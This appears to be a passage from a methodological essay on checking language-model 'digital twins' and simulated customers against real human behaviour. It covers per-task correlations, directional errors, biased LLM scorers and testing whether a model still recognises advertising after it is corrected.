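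A single score across all areas would hide large differences between tasks. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) compared people's answers with those of digital twins built on GPT-4.1 mini. The correlation was 0.86 for buying products at different prices, but only 0.39 for a puzzle in which people judge a detailed description more likely than a general one, and between 0.34 and 0.50 for tasks where an irrelevant number sways people's estimates. The study recommends trusting the twins on the pricing task and correcting them on the others. It does not give a minimum sample of human answers. For a simple percentage from a random sample, about 100 answers give a margin of error of 10 percentage points, and about 1,000 give a margin of 3.

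The developer should report errors by direction, because their average size doesn't show whether they are random or skewed towards an idealised view of people. For example, the report could track how often the learner overestimates how rational, generous or keen to buy people are.

Even a signed average error can mislead. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real purchase outcomes and found that the simulated customers stayed interested in the particular cases where the real ones had lost interest, rather than being uniformly too agreeable. Making every simulated customer a little more reluctant would correct the average but misrepresent the people who did want to buy. Errors therefore need to be broken down by type of person as well as by area.

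If a language model scores the records, it should score both the real and the simulated ones, as in that study, so that its mistakes tend to cancel. The study cites work showing that a 90% accurate scorer can still bias an estimate by about 30% when its mistakes are correlated. Records of conduct also shouldn't be the only benchmark. A developer who cares about ideals should test those separately, against what people say in confidence.

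Finally, the developer should check that the corrected model still recognises persuasion. Removing advertisements could leave a model unable to identify one, and warnings about motives in a prompt only partly make up for that. Tice and colleagues mention research in which including some toxic text in pretraining helped models learn to represent it and eventually made them safer. The same may be true of sales copy. A suitable test would mix paid and unpaid reviews of the same products, ask the model who stands to gain from each, and compare its hits and false alarms before and after the correction. For example, a corrected model might put the share of adventure-minded buyers at 30% but no longer be able to tell a brochure from an owner's letter. A brochure pasted into a prompt could then push its estimate back towards 75%.
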